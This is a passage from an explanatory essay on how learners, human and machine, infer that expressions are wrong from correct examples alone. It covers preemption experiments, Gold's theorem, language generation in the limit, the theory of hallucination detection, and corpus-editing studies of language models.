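*Learners restrict their linguistic generalizations using preemption but not entrenchment* (Samara and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments of this kind with adults and children. The experiments with children used animal nouns such as "squeako" because invented verbs are hard to teach to children. All five experiments found evidence of preemption but not of entrenchment, and three gave positive evidence against entrenchment. Ambridge worked on both this project and the 2015 study that had pointed the other way.

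Learners saw 64 competing uses in a short experiment, whereas the recorded conversations that Wang and colleagues counted had only 15 such uses for "smile" in 26 million words. The experiments show that learners can use preemption when the evidence is plentiful, but not whether ordinary speech supplies enough. Learners may make up for sparse evidence by sharing it between words. Perek and Goldberg (2017) taught adults six invented verbs and two constructions with slightly different meanings. When one verb appeared in only one construction, even where the other would have suited the meaning better, participants became more cautious with that verb and with other verbs they had learned. If children do the same, a few hundred sentences with phrases like "made her laugh" and "made him cry" could help them rule out "smiled the baby".

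Entrenchment may build up over years, too slowly for a laboratory session to reveal, and the 2015 ratings, where its effect appeared only from the age of nine, are consistent with that. But the preemption group showed an effect in no more time, after hearing the same verbs equally often, so any effect of familiarity alone must be at least much weaker. The correlations with overall frequency in real languages may then come partly from the preempting uses included in the total. The "un-" results are harder to explain that way, because "squeeze" and "release" are separate words and uses of one don't count toward the frequency of the other. Those results are the best remaining evidence that familiarity has some effect of its own.

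The entrenchment group didn't treat the missing sentence as wrong, and they had good reason not to. Freddie had never described "chila" happening without an agent, so he had never needed to say "chila kem".

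## When can a learner tell from correct examples alone that something is wrong?

The adults who learned Freddie's language interpreted a missing sentence according to why Freddie might have left it out. Mathematicians have studied a more abstract form of this problem since the 1960s. In the hardest version, a learner sees only correct sentences, in an order that an opponent picks, so the absence of a sentence proves nothing. If the sentences are instead drawn at random from the language, a sentence's absence can become strong evidence that it is incorrect.

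### Gold's game

In 1967, E. Mark Gold described language learning as a game. A language is a set of sentences, and the learner starts with a list of candidate languages, one of which is the true language. An adversary presents sentences of the true language one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, but must present every sentence at least once. After each sentence the learner guesses a language, and nobody tells the learner whether the guess is right. The learner identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, every guess is correct, even if the learner doesn't know when that point has come.

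Some collections of candidate languages are easy to learn from correct examples alone. If the candidates are all the finite languages (those with a limited number of sentences), the learner can always guess exactly the set of sentences seen so far. Once every sentence in the language has appeared, the guess is correct and no longer changes.

Adding a single infinite language to this collection makes success impossible. Take the phrases "a good film", "a very good film", "a very, very good film" and so on. In the infinite language, speakers can repeat "very" without limit. The finite languages include one that allows no "very", one that allows at most one, one that allows at most two, and so on. Adapted to this case, the informal proof given by Johnson (2004), in *Gold’s Theorem and Cognitive Science*, goes as follows:

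1. The adversary presents "a good film" over and over. This may be the only phrase in the language, so a successful learner must eventually guess the language with no "very".
2. As soon as the learner guesses that, the adversary adds "a very good film" and alternates between the two phrases. The learner must eventually guess the language with at most one "very".
3. The adversary adds "a very, very good film", and continues in the same way.

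If the learner gets stuck on a wrong guess at some stage, the adversary keeps repeating the phrases presented so far, and the learner fails on a finite language. If the learner never gets stuck, the adversary eventually presents every phrase, so the true language is the unlimited one. But the learner has then guessed finite languages infinitely many times, so it never settles on the right answer. Every learner therefore fails on at least one of the languages.

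A new correct sentence will eventually contradict a guess that is too small, but no correct sentence will ever contradict one that is too large. This is the abstract form of Baker's paradox about "donate". Labels would solve the problem. If the adversary also had to present every wrong phrase, labeled as wrong, the learner could guess the unlimited language until a labeled phrase arrived, and then lower the maximum to fit.

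The theorem is about collections of languages, so the complexity of any one language doesn't matter. A learner who always guesses English will identify English. An infinite collection is also easy if no two of its languages share a sentence, because the first sentence identifies the language. Johnson lists several misreadings of the theorem by well-known authors, including the claim that natural languages are unlearnable because their grammar is so complicated.

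The theorem covers every learner, including those with biases or clever strategies. For example, a learner might reject a larger language after seeing 1,000 sentences without any of the extra ones that language allows. This strategy uses indirect negative evidence, but it doesn't help in Gold's game because the adversary can always withhold the extra sentences for longer.

The theorem therefore applies to children only if the languages a child could learn form a collection like the one with "very". Some linguists conclude that they don't, because children are born with restrictions on which languages they consider. One can also accept Gold's proof but doubt that a child's parents behave like the adversary.

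### Tell-tales

In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections of languages a learner can identify. Every language in the collection needs a tell-tale, which is a finite set of its sentences that no smaller candidate lying entirely inside that language contains in full. Once the learner has seen the tell-tale, it can safely guess the language, because the correct answer can't be a smaller language inside it.

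The unlimited language has no tell-tale, because any finite set of its phrases also fits within a smaller language. If the longest phrase in the set has twelve "very"s, for example, the language with a maximum of twelve contains the whole set.

An easier collection has one candidate for each positive whole number, containing that number's multiples. The first candidate is all the positive whole numbers, the second is the even numbers, the third is the multiples of 3, and so on. The tell-tale for the multiples of 6 is the number 6 itself. The only candidates that contain 6 are the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and none of these is a smaller set inside the multiples of 6. The learner can guess the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen so far. After 12 and 20, it guesses the multiples of 4. If 6 appears next, it changes its guess to the even numbers.

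*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) studies an easier goal, in which a learner can name several candidate languages and succeeds if the true one is among them. For the phrases with "very", two candidates are enough: the unlimited language and the smallest language that contains all the phrases seen so far. The learner's list will eventually include the true language, but the learner still can't tell whether the next longer phrase is wrong.

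### Speaking correctly without knowing the language

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) keeps Gold's adversary but changes the learner's task. The learner has to produce a new sentence in the language, one the adversary hasn't presented yet, rather than name the language. It succeeds if, from some point on, every sentence it produces meets this requirement. All the candidate languages have to be infinite, or the learner could run out of new sentences. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the learner can succeed for every countable collection of such languages, meaning one whose members can be put in a numbered list.

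One of their examples shows how much easier the new task is. Each candidate is a set of evenly spaced whole numbers that goes up forever from some starting point or extends forever in both directions. No learner can always identify the right candidate, because the adversary can show it 0, 1, 2 and so on until it guesses "starts at 0", then show it −1 and continue upward until it guesses "starts at −1", and so on. But a learner that has seen 10 and 14 can safely say 18, 22 and 26 without knowing where the sequence starts, because every candidate that contains 10 and 14 also contains those numbers.

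In other collections, the remaining candidates may have no unseen sentence in common, so the general method is more elaborate. At step $t$, the learner considers the first $t$ candidates on the list and crosses out any that lack a sentence the adversary has presented. Of the rest, it keeps those that lie inside every remaining candidate earlier on the list, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan call critical. Each critical candidate lies inside the one before it, and the learner produces an unseen sentence from the last one.

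Suppose the candidate languages are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The true language is the even numbers, and the adversary first shows 12, 8, 20 and 16.

| Step | New example | New candidate | Last critical language | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | Multiples of 1 | Multiples of 1 | 1 (wrong) |
| 2 | 8 | Multiples of 2 | Multiples of 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | Multiples of 3 (lacks 8) | Multiples of 2 | 2 |
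| 4 | 16 | Multiples of 4 | Multiples of 4 | 4 |

At step 4 the learner is using the wrong language but still produces a correct number. The method works because the true language eventually joins the chain permanently. Any earlier candidate that doesn't contain all of the true language drops out when the adversary presents a sentence the candidate lacks. After the true language joins, the last language in the chain is either the true one or a subset of it, though the learner never finds out which.

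The learner avoids invalid sentences by covering less of the language. The last language in the chain may keep narrowing, so that the learner produces less and less of what it could correctly say. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that this loss is often unavoidable. For most collections of languages, no learner in a broad class that includes next-token predictors can avoid invalid sentences and also eventually be able to produce every valid one. With negative examples, a learner can do both for every countable collection.

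Kalavasis and colleagues point out that a program whose only output is "I am a language model" never says anything false. A chatbot that answered every question with "I don't know" would be equally safe. Correct examples are therefore enough for a learner to stay within the language if it can choose what to say, but a chatbot has to respond to questions its users choose. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their result to learners that must continue a given prompt. They still assume that the adversary eventually presents every sentence of the language, whereas real training text never includes some facts, such as Jago Pere's birthday.

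### Detecting false statements

A hallucination is a plausible but false output. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether a program could learn to detect hallucinations from true statements alone. In their version of the game, each candidate language is the set of all statements that are true in one possible world. The adversary presents the true statements of the actual world one by one. The detector can also check whether a language model can output any given statement. After each step, the detector outputs a verdict on whether the model hallucinates, meaning that at least one of the model's possible outputs is false. The detector succeeds if its verdict is correct from some point on.

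Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the game with the multiples of a number. If the true statements are the even numbers, a model that outputs the multiples of 4 does not hallucinate, but one that outputs the multiples of 3 does, because some of them, such as 3 and 9, are odd. A detector can succeed for this collection because every language in it has a tell-tale. It can use the greatest common divisor of the examples to settle on the even numbers, and then flag the 3. Karbasi and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that no detector can succeed for this collection.

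A small change makes the example fail as intended. Suppose the true numbers may stop at some maximum, so that the candidates include "even numbers up to 10" and "even numbers up to 12" as well as all the even numbers. The model outputs all the even numbers. The adversary presents 2 repeatedly until the detector reports that the model hallucinates, which it must eventually do because 2 might be the only true number. The adversary then adds 4 and repeats both numbers until the detector reports a hallucination again, and so on with each further even number. Every even number eventually appears, so the model was right all along, but the detector has reported a hallucination infinitely many times.

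In their first theorem, Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for exactly those collections of languages that a learner can identify. One direction is straightforward, because a detector that can identify the true language can check more and more of the model's outputs against it and will eventually find any false one.

Conversely, someone with a working detector can use it to identify the language by treating each candidate language as if it were a model's output. A candidate that lacks some true statement is ruled out when the adversary presents that statement. Correct examples can't rule out a candidate that contains everything true plus something false, but the detector eventually flags it as hallucinating. From some point on, the first candidate on the list that passes both tests is the true language. A method that could reliably detect false statements from true examples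 alone would therefore also solve Gold's problem, which is impossible for most collections of languages.

In their second theorem, the adversary now presents every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label. The detector reports that the model hallucinates as soon as a statement labeled false is among the model's outputs, and until then reports that it doesn't. Any false output the model has will eventually appear with its label, so this works for every countable collection.

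Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training on human feedback. The theorems show that labels can supply information that true statements lack, but not that labels are the only remedy. Other information, such as how often each kind of statement should appear, might also help.

### Errors that never stop completely

Kleinberg and Mullainathan require the learner to stop making mistakes at some point, which no real language model has done. Two papers from 2026 instead allow mistakes to continue forever but limit how often they occur. Suppose a program is wrong only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It makes 20 errors in the first million steps and 30 in the first billion, so its error rate falls toward zero even though the errors never end.

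In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) found collections for which no learner can stop making errors altogether, but some learner can bring the share of errors arbitrarily close to zero. For any error rate one chooses, such as one in ten, there is also a collection for which that rate is the best achievable. For another collection, the adversary can prevent a given learner from ever producing a correct new sentence.

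All of these collections are uncountable, meaning that no numbered list can include all their languages. Every language that a grammar or computer program can define does fit on such a list, so the 2024 result already guarantees that errors can stop for those languages.

Panigrahi and colleagues also show that a low error rate can mislead. A program that mostly repeats a few correct sentences, and otherwise produces new false ones, makes few errors per step even though most of its distinct sentences are false. So they also study learners that can't repeat a sentence. An evaluator of chatbots faces a similar choice between measuring false answers as a share of all replies and as a share of only the replies that commit to an answer.

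*Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) studies a setting closer to real training text, because the adversary can permanently withhold part of the language. If the adversary reveals only 10 percent, a learner that must eventually stop making errors is guaranteed to cover 5 percent of the language. If the learner can keep making errors at a rate that falls toward zero, it is guaranteed to cover 90 percent, which is everything the adversary withheld. It does this by mixing safe sentences with occasional exploratory ones that may be false.

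This is less useful than it sounds, because a learner can cover a fact, in the sense of Strauss and colleagues, without knowing that it is true. For example, a learner could explore by trying every possible sentence once, at longer and longer intervals. It would eventually state Jago Pere's true birthday, but it would also state the 364 wrong dates without knowing which one was right, so nobody could learn the date from it.

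### When absence counts as evidence

In Gold's game, a sentence's absence from the examples is never evidence against it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with two candidate languages, one containing all strings and the other only strings of even length. The adversary can present a million even-length strings and then an odd-length one, so no fixed number of even-length examples rules out the language of all strings.

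Most people would conclude long before the millionth string that the language contains only even-length strings. If all strings were possible and about half had odd length, ten even-length strings in a row would be very unlikely. The chance that a string has even length is about 1/2 under the larger language and 1 under the smaller, so ten such strings favor the smaller language by about $2^{10}$, or 1,024, to 1.

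Psychologists call this preference for the smaller hypothesis the size principle. If examples are drawn at random from a set of $N$ equally likely items, each particular example has probability $1/N$, so a smaller set that fits all the examples gives each of them a higher probability. Suppose the numbers 12, 8, 20 and 16 are drawn with replacement from a set of numbers between 1 and 100. There are 50 even numbers in this range and 25 multiples of 4, so these four draws are $(50/25)^4$, or 16, times as probable if the set is the multiples of 4 as they are if it is the even numbers. The smaller set can still be the wrong choice, since four draws from the even numbers would all be multiples of 4 about once in 16 tries. A later draw of 6 would correct the mistake, because 6 is even but not a multiple of 4.

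The same reasoning applies to verbs. Suppose a verb that allows two constructions uses the second one 10 percent of the time. A learner has heard a new verb $n$ times, always in the first construction. If the verb allows only the first, this was certain to happen. If it allows both, the probability is $0.9^n$. The evidence therefore favors the restrictive hypothesis by

$$\frac{1}{0.9^n}$$

to 1. For 5 uses, this is only about 1.7 to 1. For 50 uses, it is about 194 to 1.

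The learner must also consider what seemed likely beforehand. If 9 out of 10 similar verbs allow both constructions, the odds start at 9 to 1 in favor of both. After 5 uses they are still about 5 to 1 in favor, but after 50 they are about 22 to 1 against.

The same arithmetic applies to pretraining. Under its $-\log p$ penalty, a model that reserves 10 percent of its probability for a construction that never follows a given verb incurs an extra penalty of $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105, each time the verb appears. Over 50 uses, the extra penalty adds up to about 5.27, the logarithm of 194. Training that lowers the penalty therefore moves probability away from continuations that repeatedly fail to appear, even though nobody has labeled them as wrong.

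Random sampling alone is not enough. Kalavasis and colleagues proved their negative result for examples drawn independently at random, and Karbasi and colleagues state that their negative results also hold for random data. In both cases, the learner doesn't know how likely each sentence is. A phrase with twenty "very"s might be correct but have a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing, so its absence from a large corpus isn't evidence that it is wrong. The calculation for verbs works because it assumes that the second construction should occur 10 percent of the time.

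### Who picked the examples?

Suppose a friend has a rule for numbers in mind and gives 12, 8, 20 and 16 as examples. If the friend drew these at random from the numbers that fit, the learner is justified in preferring "multiples of 4" to "even numbers" by 16 to 1. But suppose the learner picked the four numbers, and the friend only confirmed that each one fits. The friend would have said yes to all four under either rule, so the answers don't favor one rule over the other.

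In strong sampling, the examples are drawn from the set that the learner is trying to discover. In weak sampling, they come from somewhere else, and the learner finds out only that they belong to the set. Under weak sampling, an example can rule out any hypothesis that excludes it, but the absence of other examples isn't evidence for or against any hypothesis.

People can reason in both ways. Hsu and Griffiths (2009), in *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning*, applied the distinction to verbs that may or may not allow two constructions. A learner trying to work out how speakers produce sentences should treat a sentence's absence as evidence against it, but a learner trying only to separate good sentences from bad ones, wherever they come from, should not. Participants reasoned in one way or the other depending on how the experimenters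 presented the task.

However, people don't follow the size principle reliably. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) tested it by having participants judge which other things share a property. Participants followed the principle more often when the task made strong sampling explicit than when sampling was weak or unspecified, but not consistently.

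The results with Freddie's language also make sense in these terms. The preemption group heard "chila gos" 64 times where "chila kem" would have done as well, which is strong evidence that the language doesn't allow "chila kem". For the entrenchment group, the expected number of uses of "chila kem" was zero whether or not the language allowed it.

### Observed and expected frequencies

To use absence as evidence, a learner needs some idea of how often the missing expression should have occurred. The linguist Anatol Stefanowitsch proposed estimating this from a corpus and comparing the estimate with the observed count. The estimate assumes that verbs and constructions combine at random.

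For example, suppose a corpus contains a million uses of verbs, and 10,000 of them (1 percent) are in the frame of "gave the library the books". A verb that occurs 2,000 times should then appear in that frame about 20 times. If it never does, its absence is unlikely to be due to chance, which would produce that result only about two times in a billion. A verb that occurs 30 times should appear in the frame 0.3 times on average and has a 74 percent chance of never appearing in it, so its absence is uninformative.

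The chi-square measures of Ambridge, Barak and colleagues rest on the same comparison. It improves on raw counts, but it crudely assumes that verbs and frames combine at random. "Sleep" would be missing from the frame of "gave the library the books" even if the grammar allowed it, because people rarely want to describe transferring something to someone by sleeping. The comparison shows that the absence is not an accident, but not whether the reason is grammar, meaning or the lack of any occasion to say such a thing. Goldberg recommends counting only the occasions when a speaker wanted to express the relevant meaning. This gives a better estimate, but someone has to recognize those occasions.

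The strength of the evidence also depends heavily on the expected share. This table shows how strongly a complete absence favors the restrictive hypothesis:

| Expected share of the missing construction | After 5 uses | After 50 uses | After 500 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.69 to 1 | 194 to 1 | More than $10^{22}$ to 1 |
| 1% | 1.05 to 1 | 1.65 to 1 | 152 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 1.01 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 | 1.65 to 1 |

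The strength of the evidence from a missing form depends roughly on how often the verb is used, multiplied by the share of those uses expected to take that form. When this expected count reaches 3, the form's absence counts against it by about 20 to 1, but when the count is far below 1, the absence is barely evidence. In the conversations between children and caregivers that Wang and colleagues counted, "laugh" occurred 1,781 times and "sneeze" 461 times. If a learner expected phrases like "laughed the baby" to make up 0.1 percent of a verb's uses, their absence would count against "laughed the baby" by about 6 to 1, but against "sneezed the baby" by only 1.6 to 1. A learner who expected 1 percent would have strong evidence against both.

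A learner can infer almost nothing from the absence of a fact about a rare item. Suppose writers state a birthday in one out of every 200 mentions of a person, and the corpus mentions Jago Pere five times. The expected number of birthday sentences is 0.025, so finding none is unsurprising, and their absence gives no reason to prefer one date over another. Many facts about obscure people appear once or never, and the share that appear exactly once sets a rough lower limit on how often a base model gets such facts wrong.

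The learner can still recognize that all 365 dates are equally well supported. So correct examples can sometimes show that a question is open, even when they can't show which answers are wrong. A learner could use this as a reason to abstain, but the examples don't teach it to write "I don't know" when its probabilities are spread evenly.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

Gold's adversary chooses the order of the sentences to defeat one particular learner, and the learner has to succeed on every such order. Parents and websites don't present language this way. For example, nobody withholds the phrase "a very, very good film" from a child until the child has guessed wrong. An impossibility proof under these conditions rules out a guarantee of success in every case, but it doesn't show how well a learner would do on ordinary speech.

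Gold's game favors the learner in other ways. The learner has unlimited time and computing power, every example is correct, and, most importantly, the adversary must eventually present every correct sentence. Researchers have loosened some of these conditions, and *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) reviews decades of work on streams that contain errors or leave sentences out. But the original theorems hardly apply to a fact that no one ever writes down.

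The complete labeled list in the second theorem of Karbasi and colleagues gives the detector even more information. For Jago Pere alone, it would include 364 dates labeled false and one labeled true, and the labeler would have to know his birthday. The detector in their proof catches the model only after one of the model's false outputs has been labeled. It doesn't learn to recognize falsehoods in general, so it could miss a false date for years if that label came late in the list. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs in practice, and whether it could work with incorrect labels.

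Their detector also classifies the model as a whole. It counts a model as hallucinating if even one output among billions is false, and we already know that today's models hallucinate. Someone who asks about a dog's prednisone dose needs to know whether that particular answer is right, which the detector doesn't determine.

The probabilistic approach has its own questionable assumption, that the text is a random sample from the set the learner cares about. A corpus is a reasonable sample of what people write, so the absence of a phrase can be good evidence that people don't write it. But it is a poor sample of what is true, because people leave out true statements that are too obvious, dull, private or embarrassing, or that nobody has discovered. They also write false statements, sometimes more often than the corrections.

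The absence of a claim from the training text is therefore evidence against it only to the extent that the text would have mentioned it if it were true. If Albert Einstein had had a twin, his biographers would have written about it, so their silence is strong evidence that he didn't. Jago Pere could easily have a twin nobody wrote about, so the lack of any mention is only weak evidence in that case.

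## Do language models learn that an expression is unattested?

A language model assigns probabilities to sentences but keeps no list of the ones in its corpus, so it can't look up whether "Mom laughed the baby" ever appeared there. Pretraining lowers the probability of words that don't appear where the model predicted them, but it can also raise the probability of sentences nobody wrote. Researchers have tested which effect is stronger by deleting chosen sentences from a corpus and training new models on the rest.

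### How one token lowers the others

Suppose a model has read "Mom laughed" and only three tokens can come next: "at", with a probability of 0.5, "and", with 0.3, and "the", with 0.2. The last would begin the error "Mom laughed the baby". The model computes a score $z_i$ for each token and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one, so no token can gain unless others lose. The training penalty $L$ is $-\log p$ for the token that actually came next. Its gradient, meaning how fast the penalty changes as each score changes, is

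$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for the others. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient. If the next token is "at", one step of size 1 has this effect:

| Next token | Probability before | Gradient | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at | 0.50 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.68 |
| and | 0.30 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.18 |
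| the | 0.20 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.14 |

Real training takes much smaller steps and changes the model's weights instead of the scores directly, but it moves the scores in the same direction. The score of "the" fell by 0.2, exactly the probability the model had given it. This is indirect negative evidence, since a token's absence counts against it in proportion to that probability. The score of a token with a probability of 0.001 barely falls, which is one reason unattested continuations become very improbable without reaching a probability of zero.

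Training on a token always lowers the combined probability of the alternatives, but a surprising token can make other unlikely tokens more likely. Suppose the model gives "at" a probability of 0.9 and gives "the" and "and" 0.05 each. If the next token is "and", the same step raises the probability of "the" from 0.05 to about 0.09, because the update lowers the probability of "at" so much.

The gradient also acts only at the position where a token appears. "Mom made the baby laugh" competes with "Mom laughed the baby", but it doesn't contain "Mom laughed", so it doesn't directly lower the probability of "the" after those words. "Mom laughed at the joke" does, although it counts only toward entrenchment. With "donate", the competing form "Ann donated the books to the library" has "books" where the error "Ann donated the library the books" has "library", so it directly lowers the probability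 of the error. A left-to-right model should therefore learn preemption more easily with "donate" than with "laugh".

### How a sentence can help its rival

The model represents each context as a list of numbers (a vector) and each token as another vector, which is the same in every context. A token's score is the dot product of the two. Suppose the vector for "Mom laughed" is (1, 0) and the vector for "Dad giggled" is (0.8, 0.6). If training adds (0.5, 0) to the vector for "at", the score of "at" rises by 0.5 after "Mom laughed" and by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 after "Dad giggled", even if "giggled at" never occurs in the corpus.

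This sharing lets a model generalize, but it can also lead to errors. English has both "Dad boiled some water" and "Dad made some water boil". If a model learns from such verbs that the two patterns go together, seeing "Mom made the baby laugh" may raise the probability it gives to "Mom laughed the baby". Researchers call this indirect positive evidence.

Models do learn from indirect evidence. Yao, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences in Language Models*, trained models that never saw sentences like "gave him a book" or "gave a book to him". When tested on such sentences, the models still showed humanlike preferences based on phrase length, which they must have learned from other sentences. Direct evidence also mattered. Wang and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which models learned the unusual phrase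 "a beautiful five days" partly from more common sentences that treat several months as a single unit, such as "6 months is all I need".

### Verbs that resist the passive

English speakers can turn most active sentences with an object into passives, but "One hour was lasted by the meeting" sounds wrong. In *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, Leong and Linzen (2026) had people rate active and passive sentences with 28 verbs on a 100-point scale. The passive scored about 62 points lower than the active for verbs of duration such as "last", but only about 9 points lower for verbs like "hit" and "push".

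They then trained five small models on 100 million words of web text, roughly the amount of language an English speaker encounters by adolescence. For each verb, they measured the drop in log-probability from the active sentence to the passive, which they call the passive drop. The models' passive drops correlated with the human ones at about 0.9, while the ratio of active to passive uses in the corpus correlated at 0.62. On an older and noisier set of ratings for 475 verbs, the models' correlation was only 0.42. The models had learned something about which verbs resist the passive beyond what the counts alone would give, but not equally well for all verbs.

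To find out what the models had learned this from, Leong and Linzen edited the training corpus. "Drop" appeared in 3,279 active sentences and 1,146 passive ones. They kept 3,253 of the actives and only 18 of the passives, giving "drop" the same ratio of actives to passives as "last", about 181 to 1. They did this for twelve pairs of verbs and trained new models on each edited corpus. The fall in log-probability from active to passive grew by 2 to 4 points for every edited verb, with no significant change for other verbs. But it usually remained much smaller than the fall for the verb whose ratio was copied.

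Deleting passives is a weak test of learning from absence, because it removes direct evidence that the passive is possible. In a stronger test, Leong and Linzen added an invented verb that appeared in up to 2,000 active sentences and never in the passive. The verb's passive drop grew with the number of active sentences. Entrenchment predicts this result. Preemption may predict it too, because an active sentence often reports the same event as the missing passive, and the experiment didn't distinguish between the two explanations.

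Leong and Linzen also tested the idea that a verb allows the passive when its object undergoes a change. They swapped "last" into sentences about dropping things, producing "lasted it into the water", and did the same with "cost" and "resemble". The passive drop shrank for "cost" and "resemble", as predicted, but not consistently for "last". The invented verb showed the opposite of the predicted effect, with a larger passive drop when it had replaced verbs like "murdered" than when it had replaced verbs like "bordered". Leong and Linzen count this as support for a role of meaning, but the result only just reached statistical significance ($p = 0.049$), and their evidence for frequency is much stronger.

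### The case for preemption

In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that language models learn specifically from competing forms. They tested 14 base models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters on 120 combinations of a verb and a construction. Eighty of these involved verbs of transfer and communication such as "donate", "explain" and "give". For each verb, they compared the surprisal ($-\log_2 p$, measured in bits per word) of the conventional and unconventional sentences.

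In Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the unconventional sentence had 2.41 more bits of surprisal per word than the conventional one for verbs that strongly favor one construction, such as "donate". The gap was 1.12 bits for verbs with a weaker preference and 0.33 for verbs like "give". In an eight-word sentence, a gap of 2.41 bits per word makes the conventional version more than 600,000 times as probable. The gaps also correlated with human preferences, and the correlation rose with model size, from 0.52 at 160 million parameters to 0.83 at 70 billion.

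These results show that the models distinguish conventional from unconventional uses, but not how they learned to do so. To separate preemption from entrenchment, Guo and colleagues compared 20 verbs that have a dominant competing form with 20 that don't, matched for overall frequency. The gap in Llama 2 was 2.36 bits per word with a competing form and 0.91 without. Entrenchment alone would predict similar gaps for both groups. However, verbs could qualify for the second group if no single construction made up more than 45 percent of their uses. Such verbs appear in several constructions, so any model that had learned which constructions go with which verbs would show a smaller gap for them.

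Their measure of preemption has a related problem. If $c$ is the number of times a verb appears in its conventional construction and $u$ the number of times in the unconventional one, the score is

$$\frac{c + 1}{c + u + 2}$$

A verb with 98 conventional uses and no unconventional ones scores 0.99, and one with 998 conventional uses scores 0.999. Preemption predicts that ten times as many competing uses will block the error more strongly, but the score hardly changes. The score mostly measures how lopsided a verb's uses are, and a good next-token predictor should reproduce that lopsidedness however it learns.

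Guo and colleagues recognize that this makes the comparison between corpus and model partly circular, so they run a test that doesn't involve the model. The preemption score correlates with human preferences at 0.58 when overall verb frequency is held constant, while overall frequency correlates with them at only 0.12 when the preemption score is held constant. These results are evidence about people, however, and a model could match people's preferences for other reasons.

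Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model on sentences with ten verbs. Tripling the conventional form widened the surprisal gap by 0.73 bits per word, while tripling the unconventional form narrowed it by only 0.29. The gap hardly changed for a control set of verbs. They take the asymmetry as a sign that conventional forms actively inhibit competing forms. They concede that the model's pretraining text already favored the conventional forms, so training on the unconventional ones had to overcome an existing preference.

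### Training without the competing sentences

A model has already learned most of its preferences before fine-tuning starts, so Wang and colleagues trained 115-million-parameter models from scratch. They used the 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers in which they had counted verbs.

For "laugh", they made two versions of the corpus. They removed all 99 competing uses, such as "made her laugh", from one version, and 99 other uses, such as "she laughed", from the other instead. Both versions contained 1,682 uses of the verb, so its overall frequency couldn't explain any difference between the resulting models. They did the same for "go", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze" and "smile", and trained models from five random starting points on each version, for 60 models in all. To help the models connect different forms of a verb, they changed "laughed" and "laughing" to "laugh"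 throughout.

The test sentences were errors of the form "Tommy laugh Mary", and none occurred in the corpus. If models learn by preemption, they should give these errors a lower probability when competing uses such as "made her laugh" stay in the training text. For the six verbs, Wang and colleagues mostly found that the models gave the errors a higher probability when those uses stayed in. The models had nonetheless learned the verbs, since after training on the full corpus they preferred "Tommy make Mary laugh" to "Tommy laugh Mary", and had the opposite preference for verbs like "hit".

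Wang and colleagues conclude that the models treat "made her laugh" as evidence for "laughed her", because verbs like "boil" appear in both patterns. This may be right, but their comparison allows another explanation. The corpus that kept the competing uses had 99 sentences like "she laughed at the joke" removed, and such sentences directly lower the probability of an object after "laughed". Removing them could make errors like "laughed her" more probable even if the competing uses did not support those errors. Comparing each edited corpus with the full one would help separate the two explanations.

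Their second piece of evidence comes from measurements during training. Whenever a batch of text contained a competing use, they measured the penalties for "Tommy laugh Mary" and "Tommy make Mary laugh" just before and just after the model trained on it. The two penalties usually moved together, while preemption predicts that one rises as the other falls. But the test sentences share every word except "make", so an update that made "Tommy" or "laugh" more probable would lower both penalties, whatever the model had learned about the constructions.

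The results also vary between verbs. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary word forms, split into pieces as most language models split them, the effects for "sneeze" and "smile" changed direction and favored preemption. "Smile" has only 15 competing uses in the corpus, which may explain why its result is unstable.

They then removed the competing uses of every verb at once, 7,452 in all, and compared this with removing the same number of other uses. This time the errors were slightly less probable when the competing uses stayed in, as preemption predicts. Most of the effect remained when they removed only the 4,675 competing uses of intransitive verbs, though not for "laugh". Sentences like "made him cry" and "made her sneeze" may together make "smiled the baby" less probable, much as the adults in Perek and Goldberg's study became cautious about one invented verb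 after learning about another. The effect is weak, though, and the comparison corpus had also lost some ordinary sentences with objects, such as "hit the ball", which could make every pattern with an object a little less probable.

These models also had less information than a child does. They received the words "made her laugh" but did not observe the event, so they had to infer from text alone that the speaker could have been choosing between two ways to describe it. *The crosslinguistic acquisition of sentence structure* describes a simpler computational learner that received the intended meaning along with the verb. By about its fifth pass through the data, it had learned which forms express causation. Most of the competition was then between those forms, so effects like preemption soon outweighed effects like entrenchment. The weak preemption in Wang and colleagues' models may therefore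 reflect missing information about meaning as much as a limit on what neural networks can learn.

### Which probability should change?

Guo and colleagues disagree with Wang and colleagues partly because the first group measures the gap between the conventional sentence and the error, while the second measures only the probability of the error.

Suppose a model gives "Tommy made Mary laugh" a probability of 8 in a billion and "Tommy laughed Mary" 1 in a billion. After more training on sentences like the first, the probabilities are 30 and 1.5 in a billion. The error has become 50% more probable, but the conventional sentence has gone from 8 to 20 times as probable as the error. Someone who looked only at that ratio might conclude that the model had learned to avoid the error.

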